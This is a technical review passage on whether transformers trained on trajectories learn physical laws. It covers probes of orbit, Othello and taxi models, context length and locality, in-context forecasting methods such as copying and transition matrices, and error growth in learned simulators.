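The finite version of the probe gave mixed results in two other settings. One was a lattice, a line of two to five positions along which an agent steps left or right or stays put. The networks did well with few positions and worse with more, and transformers did worst. With five positions, a pretrained transformer scored 0.483 on R-IB and 0.677 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored 0.782 and 0.921.

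In Othello, the pretrained transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. Yet its scores of 0.703 and 0.624 were no better than the 0.708 and 0.843 of the same architecture without pretraining. These scores came from fine-tuning on 100 examples and depend on that number. The pretrained transformer's D-IB was 0.363 with 10 examples and 0.853 with 500, while its R-IB fell as the number of examples rose.

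Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group states by which moves are legal next. To test this, they computed D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The Othello transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for the first group and 0.625 for the second, and every other network also had a lower D-IB for the first group. When they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

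Something similar could plausibly happen with orbits. Two planets that differ only in mass follow identical paths, so next-step training does not reward a network for distinguishing them.

Pretraining can still help with new tasks despite this kind of grouping. After fine-tuning to judge which colour had more pieces, the Othello transformer was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent without pretraining. Across architectures, models that scored better on the probe also tended to transfer better, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 depending on the task and measure.

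### Is the law absent or hard to reach?

*The Observer Effect in World Models*, which objects to retraining as a test, presents evidence that fine-tuning destroyed physical information in the orbit transformer. In a replication, the output of a linear probe on the frozen network's activations had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true force across 50 test sets outside the training range. After full fine-tuning on forces, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05 with the true force. Activations in the deeper layers no longer resembled the originals, and among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with speed and distance had dropped by about 0.15. The paper attributes this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had one solar mass, whereas the stars' masses varied in the original training data.

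This is good evidence that a network can have information about force before fine-tuning and still predict forces poorly afterward. It is weaker evidence that the network learned Newton's law. A linear probe on the raw positions reached a correlation of 0.45, but force is a nonlinear function of position, so a network with random weights would be a fairer baseline. The formula extracted from the probe's output contains a 1/r² term plus a second term that also depends on distance and the star's mass. Narrow data could explain the poor forces in the solar-system test, which has only one star, but not in the test that produced the five formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned on stars of many masses.

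Fine-tuning can also err in the other direction. *The Observer Effect in World Models* includes a simulated supernova that every network in the study predicted badly. A linear probe for internal energy on the frozen activations was off by 140 per cent on average. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18 per cent, presumably because the network learned the new task during fine-tuning. The paper calls such fine-tuning the inductive bias probe, but the actual probe compares many copies of a network, each fine-tuned on a small dataset. The paper's criticism therefore applies most directly to the force tests.

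Vafa and colleagues can partly answer the objection that fine-tuning may erase a network's information about distance. They define a foundation model as a learning algorithm that includes fine-tuning, and they measure how it behaves when someone adapts it to a new task. A network that loses this information during adaptation still fails to use Newtonian mechanics on the new task. Their result is therefore defensible as a finding about adaptation, but not about what the network contained before.

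A similar but earlier dispute, over whether a network had learned the street map of Manhattan, has gone further. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and co-authors trained transformers on taxi routes through the borough. The street maps they reconstructed from one network's routes looked incoherent, and they concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the real map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of that network, which had been trained on random walks. From these they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

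They also edited the activations to move the encoded position to a different intersection, one step from the destination. The network then chose the correct move for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 sampled cases. Inserting a randomly chosen intersection worked in 8 per cent of cases.

The network's errors occurred largely because it lost track of its current position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, and on long, unfamiliar routes the signal for the current position weakens until signals for other intersections interfere with it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the signal for the correct position, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on a test with forced detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent.

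They also found that intersections allowing the same turns have similar representations in this network but remain distinguishable. The grouping even helps, because when the network confuses two such intersections, its next turn is still legal. Evidence that a network groups states by their legal moves is therefore not evidence that it fails to represent the individual states.

Two other taxi networks, trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, behaved poorly and also had poor maps. In these networks, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7 and 17.1 per cent of intersections to the same standard.

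It isn't clear which of these cases the orbit transformer resembles. Liu and colleagues found that even position can be read only roughly from the token representations in its first layer, with an R² of about 0.86, and they argue that a network without accurate positions can't compute accurate forces. Later layers might sharpen the estimate, as the correlation of 0.91 suggests. But that correlation shows only that the information is present, and a network trained on perfect ellipses can predict them without using it. A test like the taxi study's intervention would change the encoded distance or force in the frozen transformer and check whether the predicted path bends as Newton's law requires. Without such a result, the evidence supports the claim that this transformer doesn't apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks, but doesn't establish that it contains nothing of the law.

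## What makes a transformer represent forces instead of ellipses?

Liu and colleagues looked for the design choices that had kept the failed orbit transformer from representing forces. They changed how positions enter the network, whether the training inputs contain noise, and how many past positions the network receives. With all three changes, a probe could read the gravitational force almost perfectly from a transformer trained only to predict positions. With only the first two changes, the network encoded the shape of the planet's ellipse more accurately than the force.

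### Bins scatter neighbouring positions

The original transformer divides each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings start out random, so the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues took the model that Vafa and colleagues released and searched for the weighted sum of an embedding's numbers that best matched the bin's true position. The R² was about 0.86 for both x and y. When they plotted a circular orbit using the positions estimated this way, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one per quadrant. They accept that the network might store position in a nonlinear form that a weighted sum would miss.

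To find out what a good map depends on, they trained small transformers on sine waves, varying the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. The shortfall from a perfect map followed a simple formula:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the shortfall by 2.5, and offsetting this takes slightly more than twice the data. Making embeddings longer than about eight numbers helped little.

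Some of the advantage of fewer bins comes from the probe. A weighted sum of 32 numbers, the embedding size in these runs, fits 64 random targets with an R² of about 0.5 by chance, but 1,024 random targets with an R² of only 0.03. Chance fitting therefore explains a factor of two in the shortfall between those vocabulary sizes, while the formula implies a factor of forty, so most of the effect is real.

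The formula doesn't explain the 0.86, though. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts a shortfall of about one ten-millionth, but the actual shortfall is 0.14. Liu and colleagues fitted it to runs with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens. When they used 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, the gains from more data slowed markedly.

Coarse bins also hide the force more directly. Over one week, the Sun's pull shifts the Earth's next position by about 0.0145 astronomical units, roughly the width of one bin. At ten times the Earth's distance from the Sun, the shift is a hundredth of a bin, and about three quarters of the planets in the original training data orbit even farther out. In the weekly sequences, a few successive positions of such a planet therefore contain almost no information about the force, however good the embeddings are.

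### Continuous coordinates need noisy training

Feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers avoids both problems. Vafa and colleagues had tried this but found bins worked better. Liu and colleagues used a simpler dataset to investigate why. In it, one planet orbits a fixed sun, and GM is 1 for every orbit. The orbits have semi-major axes (half the ellipse's longest diameter) of 0.5 to 2 and eccentricities of up to 0.8. Each record contains 100 positions, 0.2 units of time apart.

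A transformer received a planet's first 50 positions and generated the other 50. Its first errors were small, but they grew quickly, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Bins give some protection against this because they round each prediction to one of a fixed set of positions.

The remedy was to add random noise to the input positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target:

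loss = Σ |rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)|²

Here f is the network, each ε is a random draw from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. The network learns to predict correctly from slightly wrong histories, like those it receives in a rollout. A noise level of 0.1 worked best in their example. Less noise did not stop the drift, and more noise obscured the orbit.

With the best noise level, continuous coordinates did better than the best choice of bins at every data size. Without noise, bins could do better on the largest datasets, which fits what Vafa and colleagues had found.

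### Two positions or a hundred

Newton's law of motion is a second-order differential equation, so when the time step is short, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one. Liu and colleagues therefore trained one transformer that could use only the last two positions and another that could use up to 100. They then probed each transformer for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse: its two semi-axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points from the sun towards the planet's closest approach and whose length here equals the eccentricity.

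| Quantity probed | R² with 2 positions | R² with 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force: strength and both components | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse: semi-axes and Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Each figure is the best score from any layer. As the context grew from 2 to 100 positions, the force became steadily less readable and the ellipse more readable. Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian.

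The Keplerian network made better long predictions. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater robustness to noise, and simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Continuing a straight line means doubling the latest position and subtracting the one before, so independent errors of size σ in the two positions produce an error of about 2.2σ in the prediction. For σ = 0.1 that is 0.22, more than five times the 0.04 that gravity contributes to the next step at distance 1. Fitting an ellipse to a hundred noisy positions averages out much of the noise.

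Small errors also persist in a rollout. For a circular orbit of radius 1, an error of 0.002 along the direction of motion in one of the two positions changes the apparent speed by 1 per cent. This changes the period by 3 per cent, and after one revolution the planet is about 0.19 units out of place. A two-position network can't correct the error because the earlier positions are no longer in its context, whereas a network with a 100-position context can still use all 50 true positions at the end of the test.

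### How much does finding the force show?

When a model predicts a planet's next position from the previous two and the central mass is fixed, accurate prediction nearly requires the acceleration. The acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of these three positions, so a linear probe will find it in any layer that linearly encodes the predicted position and both input positions, even if the network looked up its prediction in a table. The approximation is poor where a planet passes close to the sun, because the smallest orbits in the data have only about 11 positions per revolution. Elsewhere, a high probe score for force follows largely from accurate predictions.

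Comparing the two networks is more informative. The 100-position network also predicts accurately, but its score for force is only about 0.9. Context length therefore changes what the network represents, or at least how easily a probe can read it. Part of both scores may not come from training, though. Because GM is constant, the force depends only on the current position, and a probe might approximate it from a layer of random nonlinear functions of that position. Probing an untrained network of the same design would show how much this contributes.

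It is also unclear how the network separates the force from straight-line motion. In the blog post *Physics 1 -- Attention can't exactly simulate uniform linear motion*, Liu, the first author of the orbit study, trained a single attention layer to continue a straight line. Attention forms averages with positive weights, but this task needs weights of 2 and −1. The layer only approximated the rule, by varying its weights with the input. A full transformer also has layers that can easily compute the rule, so this limitation may not apply to the whole network.

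Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, which they list as a limitation. They did not check whether altering the encoded force changed the prediction, or test the network on a new task. For orbits under an inverse-square force, as for their pendulum, Liao and Cao found that a probe could read the energy (R² of 0.80), but swapping the encoded energy had almost no matching effect on the output (a correlation of −0.02). The energy of an orbit fixes its semi-major axis, so a network may also encode the ellipse parameters without using them to make predictions.

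Probes for the state can also miss faulty dynamics. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* shows this with a simulated cart that has to swing up a pole. Adding noise to the model's dynamics while leaving its encoding of the state intact made control worse, but the probes' R² stayed at 1.

Two further tests would be fairly simple. The first is to double the encoded force at distance 1 in the two-position network, which should move the predicted position about 0.04 closer to the sun. The second is to simulate a flyby. No planet in the training data moves faster than about 1.22 at distance 1, and a body moving at 1.5 there would escape along a hyperbola. The pull on it is the same as on any planet at that distance, so a network that adds the force to straight-line motion should predict its path, while one that can only fit ellipses should fail. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based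 models generalize further in this way.

Even success would not show that the network had learned how gravity depends on mass. Because GM is fixed at 1, the network could learn only the acceleration around one particular sun, and two positions would not be enough to infer a different mass.

This also makes the remedy hard to apply to the original data, where the stars' masses vary. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) examines the same difficulty using artificial series in which each value depends on the previous two. Models fitted to a single series came close to the lowest possible error with only those two values, but a model trained on many different series needed far more. When that model also received an older excerpt from the same series, two recent values were nearly enough again, so the extra history had served to identify the process that generated the series.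 An orbit network likewise needs some history to work out the star's mass, even if it then uses only local forces.

### Does an ellipse model know a law?

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that world models are not unique and that the Keplerian network has one. Like Freeborn, Liu uses the example of people judging a ball's flight. The paper describes the Keplerian network less favorably, as a curve-fitter that lacks the governing mechanism.

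Kepler's laws cover the timing of orbits as well as their elliptical shape. The line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and the square of the period is proportional to the cube of the semi-major axis. A network needs something equivalent to predict where on the ellipse the planet will be after 0.2 units of time. The ellipse probes covered only shape and orientation, but the accuracy of the predictions implies that the network handles timing too. If it does so for every orbit of one planet around one fixed sun, it has learned a law, though one with a much narrower domain than Newton's. Liu points out that the geometric approach fails for chaotic motion, and recommends training on more varied tasks so that ellipses no longer suffice.

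However, the probes don't establish that the network continues an ellipse. The planet's orbital distance r and speed v also determine the semi-major axis a, through 1/a = 2/r − v² when GM = 1. The 100-position network might use the ellipse to estimate the planet's current velocity more accurately, then apply something like a force. Changing the encoded ellipse without changing the encoded force, and vice versa, would help distinguish these possibilities.

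### Is locality a mild assumption?

Liu and colleagues say that their inductive biases contain little knowledge of the law. Earlier systems that recovered physical laws usually built in more, such as symmetries or a preference for formulas with few terms. With its context restricted to two positions, the network still has to learn from the data that gravity points towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance.

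But a context length of two already assumes some physics, namely that the law fixes acceleration. For heat flow, a single snapshot of the temperatures is enough. Liu and colleagues took the number from Newtonian mechanics. Someone who didn't know the law and chose the context length by the accuracy of long predictions would have picked a long one, and the model would have represented ellipses. They might still have found the number by looking for the shortest context that predicts a single step well on clean data. Locality is therefore a reasonable general assumption, but choosing the exact cutoff builds in the order of the equation.

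A short context can also help in other systems, though the evidence is less clear. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) tested transformers on the logistic map, a simple formula that computes each value from the one before and can behave chaotically. The generated series matched the true period in 73.7 per cent of cases with a context of four states and in 24.5 per cent with 255. The longer context was far longer than the sequences used in training, so part of the gap comes from the unfamiliar input length.

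Liu advises against hard limits on context because they would harm long-term consistency in tasks such as video generation, and suggests encouraging some attention heads to work locally. Guo and Liu (2026) tested another way to add locality without discarding the history in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* A cellular automaton is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and its neighbours'. A transformer received eight frames of an automaton whose rule was absent from training, and had to generate the next eight with every cell correct.

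A small transformer did this in 25.8 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 99.9 per cent when Guo and Liu attached to each cell's token the 3 × 3 neighbourhood around that cell in the previous frame. The transformer still had all eight frames, which it needed to infer the rule. A larger transformer without the attached neighbourhoods averaged 85.6 per cent, and Guo and Liu concluded that the extra structure makes learning to infer rules more reliable but is not essential for it. The neighbourhood they supplied was exactly the one that the automaton's rule uses, and locality had mixed benefits in exploratory experiments on continuous systems.

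## What does a transformer compute when it continues an unfamiliar trajectory?

Some transformers can continue a trajectory from a system that was not in their training data, with no change to their weights. If nothing in training resembled the system, the weights can't hold its equation. The forecast must come from a general procedure applied to the context, which is the stretch of trajectory the transformer receives as input. Researchers have proposed several such procedures, from copying an earlier stretch to estimating how the system moves around its whole range of states.

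### Copying an earlier stretch

The simplest proposal comes from Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*. They had noticed that Chronos, a transformer pretrained on many kinds of time series, often forecasts by repeating part of its context. They turned this habit into an explicit algorithm:

1. Take the last D values of the context.
2. Search the rest of the context for the D successive values closest to them.
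3. Copy whatever followed that match, and repeat the copied stretch if the forecast has to be longer.

Suppose D is 2 and the context is 1, 4, 9, 3, 1, 5, 8, 2, 1, 4. The last two values match the first two, so the forecast begins 9, 3, 1, 5.

Transformers trained on text develop a similar component, called an induction head. If B followed A earlier in the input, the head predicts B when A appears again. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several such heads together could perform context parroting, which would help explain why language models can continue numerical series.

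### Stepping a spring forward

Other candidates are standard numerical methods for differential equations. An undamped spring with displacement x and velocity v obeys dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −ω²x, where ω is its natural frequency. If s stands for the pair (x, v), both equations fit into one, ds/dt = As, where A is a 2 × 2 matrix of constants. A computer can advance s by a time step Δt in several ways:

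- A linear multistep method combines the states and rates of change from several past steps.
- A Taylor method uses only the current state and adds ever smaller corrections: s + AΔt s + (AΔt)²s/2 + (AΔt)³s/6 and so on.
- The matrix exponential, e^(AΔt), is the sum of all the infinitely many Taylor terms. It is a single matrix that turns the current state into exactly the right next state, however long the step.

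For the undamped spring, multiplying by the matrix exponential gives

next x = x cos(ωΔt) + (v/ω) sin(ωΔt)

next v = −ωx sin(ωΔt) + v cos(ωΔt)

Take ω = 2 and a moment when the spring is stretched by 1 and momentarily at rest. With a step of 0.25, ωΔt is 0.5, so the next displacement is cos 0.5 = 0.878 and the next velocity is −2 sin 0.5 = −0.959. The other methods come close for this step but fail for a longer one:

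| Method | x after a step of 0.25 | x after a step of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step linear multistep (Adams–Bashforth) | 0.880 | 0.788 |
| Taylor, up to the third power | 0.875 | −3.500 |
| Matrix exponential (exact) | 0.878 | −0.990 |

A network could find this matrix without working out ω. The spring's first three states are (1, 0), (0.878, −0.959) and (0.540, −1.683). The step from the first state to the second gives the matrix's left column, 0.878 and −0.959. The step from the second state to the third then determines the right column, 0.240 and 0.878. The same algebra works for any system whose next state is a fixed linear function of its current one.

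### Four criteria for the use of a method

Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a way to test which of these methods a transformer uses. Each method has to compute some quantity on the way to its answer, which they call an intermediate. For the matrix exponential it is the matrix e^(AΔt), and for the other two it is AΔt or a power of it. They set four criteria:

1. A probe can read the intermediate from the activations.
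2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains almost all the variance of some layer's activations.
4. Changing the intermediate in the activations changes the output as the method predicts.

They count the first two as correlational evidence, the third as weak causal evidence and the fourth as strong causal evidence. They developed the criteria on the earlier toy task, y = wx, where w is the intermediate. Only 4 of 25 interventions on that task fully succeeded. A few networks encoded w² instead of w, so setting w to 0.5 produced outputs that fitted both 0.5 and −0.5. A network can also solve the task without computing w. Given one example (x₁, y₁), it can predict y₂ as (x₂/x₁) × y₁ instead of (y₁/x₁) × x₂, where y₁/x₁ is w.

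For the spring, Kantamneni and colleagues trained another 25 transformers, with one to five layers, on series of 65 states. The frequency and time step varied between series, so each transformer had to infer them from the context.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest R² of a probe for the intermediate | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and accuracy | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
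| Highest share of activation variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks in which the intervention beat guessing | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The intervention in the last row replaced a layer's activations with ones reconstructed from the intermediate alone. The researchers also reconstructed the activations for a different time step and checked whether the network's predictions changed to match. This worked best with the matrix exponential. The other methods scored lower, and even those scores may be a by-product of the matrix exponential, because artificial activations built from it alone gave the other methods similar scores on the first and third criteria.

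The matrix exponential is clearly the best of the three candidates, but the evidence has limits. After the intervention, 7 of the 25 networks did no better than always predicting the dataset average. The data also favour the matrix exponential, because the time step could be as long as a full oscillation, and the other methods break down over steps that long. The experiments show that the networks use a transition matrix, but not that they calculate it from a frequency, because fitting the matrix to successive states would produce the same evidence.

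With friction, the evidence is much less clear. The best scores for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.16 on the first three criteria, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter of the variance. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may use another method, or that a spring coming to rest needs less precise prediction. Yet networks trained only on springs that oscillate as they slow down could also predict heavily damped springs, which return to rest without oscillating. A transition matrix fitted to the context handles both cases, even though their textbook solutions look quite different.

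### Recovering hidden variables from past values

The spring networks received velocities as well as positions. Often a forecaster has only one measured quantity, and a single value of it doesn't determine the system's state. A pendulum at its lowest point may be swinging left or right, but its previous position shows the direction. Delay embedding generalises this by using several successive measurements as the coordinates of the state. The number of measurements that Takens's theorem requires grows with the dimension of the system's attractor, the set of states that its long-run motion stays on.

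Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, observed this in single-layer transformers. One system was a pair of masses joined by springs, whose state consists of two positions and two velocities. When a network received only one mass's position, it needed four successive values to reproduce the system's two vibration frequencies; three were not enough. In the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system, the same position occurs at two phases of the cycle. Given five past positions, the attention layer added a different correction at each phase, which allowed the next layer to distinguish them. When the network received the full state, attention gave no advantage over a plain network given only the current state.

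Even with enough measurements, a network can fail if it has too few internal dimensions to represent them. In a reaction–diffusion system measured at a single point, the dynamics were two-dimensional, but networks with two internal dimensions gave erratic results, and networks with three did better.

The study also found a limit similar to attention's trouble with straight-line motion. A lightly damped spring's next position is a weighted sum of its last two. For a stiff spring sampled 25 times a second, both weights were negative (−0.435 and −0.980), and one attention head could reproduce the motion by averaging the two positions and reversing the sign. A softer spring needed weights of about 1.2 and −0.98, and the network failed because a single average cannot give the two positions weights of opposite sign. Adding a second head solved the problem, so this failure is weak evidence about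 larger transformers.

### Counting transitions between regions

Once a network has reconstructed the state, it still has to predict how the state changes. If the system is nonlinear, no single matrix can advance x and v, but a matrix can advance the probabilities of the possible states. This matrix can be estimated by dividing the possible states into regions and recording how often the system passes from each region to each other one. The resulting table of transition rates approximates the system's transfer operator, which describes how a probability distribution over states evolves.

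Suppose there are two regions and the record reads A A A B B A A A B B A. The system was in A at the start of six transitions and stayed there in four of them, and it was in B at the start of four and stayed in two:

| From | To A | To B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If these rates continue, the system will spend 60 per cent of its time in A in the long run, wherever it starts. The matrix's eigenvalues (its spectrum) are 1 and 1/6. The eigenvalue of 1 corresponds to the long-run shares, which stay constant. The eigenvalue of 1/6 means that any departure from those shares shrinks to a sixth of its size at each step. In general, eigenvalues near 1 indicate groups of regions that the system takes a long time to leave.

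Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) argue in *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* that small transformers estimate a transfer operator from their context. They trained two-layer networks with one attention head per layer on a single coordinate of one system, then tested them on forecasting a different system. They repeated this for 100 pairs of systems. The forecasts beat simple baselines such as always predicting the mean.

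During training, the error on new trajectories from the training system fell, rose as the network overfitted, and much later fell again, a pattern known as double descent. The error on the unseen system also showed double descent, but earlier in training. Bao and colleagues infer that the network acquires information that transfers to other systems, but that what it learns about the training system limits how far this helps. The network's procedure therefore depends at least partly on its training. Across 500 pairs of systems, errors tended to be larger when the two systems' short-range statistics differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.72.

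To test for delay embedding, the researchers used the Lorenz-96 system, a simplified model of the atmosphere with an adjustable number of variables. They gave networks trained on other, three-variable systems a single coordinate from versions of Lorenz-96 with 3 to 25 variables. For each version, they found the number of past values with which a simple statistical model best matched the network's predictions. That number grew in proportion to the dimension of the attractor, and the effective dimension of the network's attention patterns grew too. The input didn't include the number of variables, so the networks must have adjusted to the data in their context.

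The researchers then built a transition matrix from each network's predictions and compared it with one estimated from the unseen system's full state. The largest eigenvalues of the two matrices closely matched, and so did the regions where the system lingers. The error in the long-run distribution shrank roughly in inverse proportion to context length, as expected for a procedure that counts transitions.

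This is good evidence that the networks' forecasts have the right statistics, but weaker evidence of how the networks produce them. The transition matrix came from outputs pooled over many contexts that ended in the same few values. A network that copied the best match in each context would also reproduce the average transition rates over such a pool. Theory shows that a two-layer transformer can count transitions, but the study did not test whether altering the supposed counts inside a network changes its forecast. Predictions for a single context might distinguish the two procedures, since counting spreads probability over everything that followed similar states, while copying predicts only one continuation.

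The result nevertheless fits the spring study. In both, the best-supported candidate is a map from the state at one time step to the state at the next, rather than a formula for the state's rate of change.

### What better forecasts from longer contexts show

Before these studies, *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (Liu, Boullé and colleagues, 2024) tested the language model LLaMA-2 on number series from various systems, written as strings of digits. The model had been trained on text and received no instructions. Its error fell approximately as a power of the context length, a relation the paper calls an in-context scaling law. In one test, the series came from a four-state random process with transition rates drawn at random, so the rule could not have been in its training data. In another test, which used a noisy version of the logistic map, the model predicted both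 the average and the spread of the next value.

The paper's title says the model learns governing principles, but the paper's baselines suggest a more modest reading. On the random process, a program that counts pairs of successive states improved similarly with more context. Zhang and Gilpin later showed that copying also produces a scaling law. A longer context contains closer matches to the present, and the distance to the best match shrinks as L^(−1/d), where L is the context length and d is the attractor's dimension. On a two-dimensional attractor, four times as much context halves the error. Exponents estimated from individual chaotic systems followed this rule, with a rank correlation of about 0.85. A forecaster can therefore improve steadily with context without using any equation.

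Successive points on a trajectory also carry less information than the same number of independent points, because neighbouring points are so alike. *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning* (Letey, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a solvable model of in-context linear regression, that correlated examples act like a shorter context of independent ones when the final query is uncorrelated with them. If the query is also correlated with the examples, as the next point on a trajectory would be, the error is lower, especially with the softmax attention that ordinary transformers use.

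### Do newer models do better than copying?

Zhang and Gilpin compared their copying algorithm with six pretrained forecasting models on 135 chaotic systems. With a context of 512 points, copying had the lowest forecast error and best reproduced the shape of the attractor. Its forecasts stayed usable for 2.15 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow about 2.7-fold), compared with 1.68 for Chronos and about 1 or less for three other models. Copying also used about a millionth as much computation as Chronos.

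Chronos forecast better than copying when the context was short, partly because it could continue a local trend. Moirai and Time-MoE had slightly lower errors than copying on a turbulent wake behind a cylinder, but copying did much better than both over the first 50 steps on recordings from electronic circuits. Several of the models that did worse than copying produced forecasts that flattened out towards the average.

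Researchers later built models specifically for chaotic systems. In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) trained a transformer of the same name on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, which they made by mutating and combining 129 known ones. It forecast about 9,300 other systems better than Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and the small recurrent network DynaMix. They kept 20 of the known systems and all their descendants out of training, so the training data contained no close relatives of the test systems.

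Even so, a close relative of copying still rivals these models. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, stripped DynaMix down part by part until little more than this rule remained:

next state = successor of nearest neighbour + α × (current state − nearest neighbour)

The nearest neighbour is the context point closest to the current state. Suppose the current state is 1.02, its nearest neighbour is 1.00, and the context point after that neighbour is 1.30. If α is 0, the forecast is 1.30, which is pure copying. If α is 1, the forecast adds the gap of 0.02 to give 1.32. Values slightly above 1 make gaps grow, as they do in a chaotic system.

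On 54 chaotic systems, with contexts of 2,000 points, this rule and a version with one more parameter were competitive with Panda, Chronos and DynaMix. Fixing α at 1.006, a value chosen on other systems, worked about as well as training a separate network on each test system. The α that minimised one-step error was usually below 1, whereas fitting α to the long-run behaviour gave a median of about 1.01. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that training on next-step prediction pushes a forecaster towards copying, even when the system never repeats.

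Such forecasts are less reliable when the system changes. In the benchmark *Noise Titration* (2026), Chronos-2 was generally the strongest of the pretrained models on chaotic systems. All the pretrained models did worse when the system's parameters drifted or switched, while FERN, a spectral model trained for the task, kept its error low. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) reports that Panda accurately forecast several cycles of a simulated food chain, but couldn't reliably tell whether the food chain would eventually collapse.

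### Is a general forecasting method knowledge of a law?

A transformer that correctly fits a transition matrix to an undamped spring's trajectory comes close to learning the spring's law. Even if the context shows only small swings, the matrix gives the right next state for every combination of position and velocity, including those in large swings. Its diagonal entries equal cos(ωΔt), so anyone who knows the time step can recover the frequency, provided the step is shorter than half an oscillation. But the matrix doesn't capture how the frequency depends on mass and stiffness, so a heavier weight on the same spring would require a new context. The network's weights would hold a more general rule than the law of springs, namely that the next state is a fixed linear function of the current one.

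For a nonlinear system, the case is much weaker. A transfer operator with infinitely fine regions would determine the motion as fully as the equation does, but a finite context supplies counts only for regions that the trajectory has visited. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with a simple oscillator that settles into a repeating cycle. If the context contains only the cycle, neither copying nor the version with α = 1 can correctly predict how the system approaches the cycle from outside. Refitting α to one short trajectory from outside the cycle improved the prediction, though it still differed from the true motion.

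The amount of data needed also suggests that the transformer is not using a law. If the copying error shrinks as L^(−1/d), halving it on a ten-dimensional attractor takes about a thousand times as much context. Someone who knew the form of the equation would need only enough data to estimate its few constants.

Physicists depend on context too, since Newton's law doesn't predict an orbit until someone has estimated the sun's mass from observations. But the law already specifies how the pull changes with mass and distance, including in arrangements nobody has recorded. Copying and counting rely only on the assumption that similar states have similar futures. Copying would therefore fail the earlier test of adding a second heavy body near a planet's orbit, because the record contains no examples of the second body's pull.

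Such a forecasting method therefore amounts to knowing a law only when the class of systems is narrow enough for the method to give the right answer in every state, as it does for springs. Zhang and Gilpin argue that a model which can't beat copying has probably not learned the physics. A model that does beat copying hasn't necessarily learned the physics either, since it may be averaging over more neighbours or following a trend. Zhang and Gilpin recommend tests that copying can't pass, such as inferring an unmeasured parameter or predicting a system's behaviour after a parameter moves into a range that the context doesn't cover.

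## Do learned simulators stay accurate over long runs and outside their training range?

A physical law holds for any length of time wherever its conditions are met, so long rollouts and unfamiliar conditions are natural tests of whether a network has learned one. Both tests need careful interpretation, because a simulation can diverge from the true trajectory even when it uses the exact law, and a model that has learned the wrong law can stay stable indefinitely.

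### How one-step errors grow

Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, split the error in a rollout into two parts:

next error ≈ new one-step error + J × current error

J describes how strongly a small change in the model's input changes its output. For a field it is a matrix, because the model may amplify some patterns of error and damp others. If J is a single number and each step adds an error of 0.001, the total error after 50 steps is about 0.01 when J is 0.9, 0.05 when J is 1, and 1.16 when J is 1.1.

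Next-step training reduces the new error at each step but doesn't directly constrain how much the model amplifies errors from earlier steps. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, measured both for five designs of large physics model on eight equations. The error on the first step was almost uncorrelated with how much the error then grew over ten steps (rank correlation 0.04). Poseidon had the largest average first-step error, 0.072, but its error grew only 2.1-fold, while DPOT's started at 0.019 and grew 4.3-fold.

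Error growth also depends on what the network outputs. Ainslie and colleagues compared 29 models of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test case in one dimension. Networks that directly predicted the next state strongly amplified some errors. Those that estimated the rate of change and used a numerical integrator to step forward in time kept J close to 1, because a short step barely changes the state.

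### The limit set by chaos

In a chaotic system, the true dynamics also amplify errors. The Lyapunov exponent λ gives the average rate, so that a small initial error grows roughly as

error(t) = error(0) × e^(λt)

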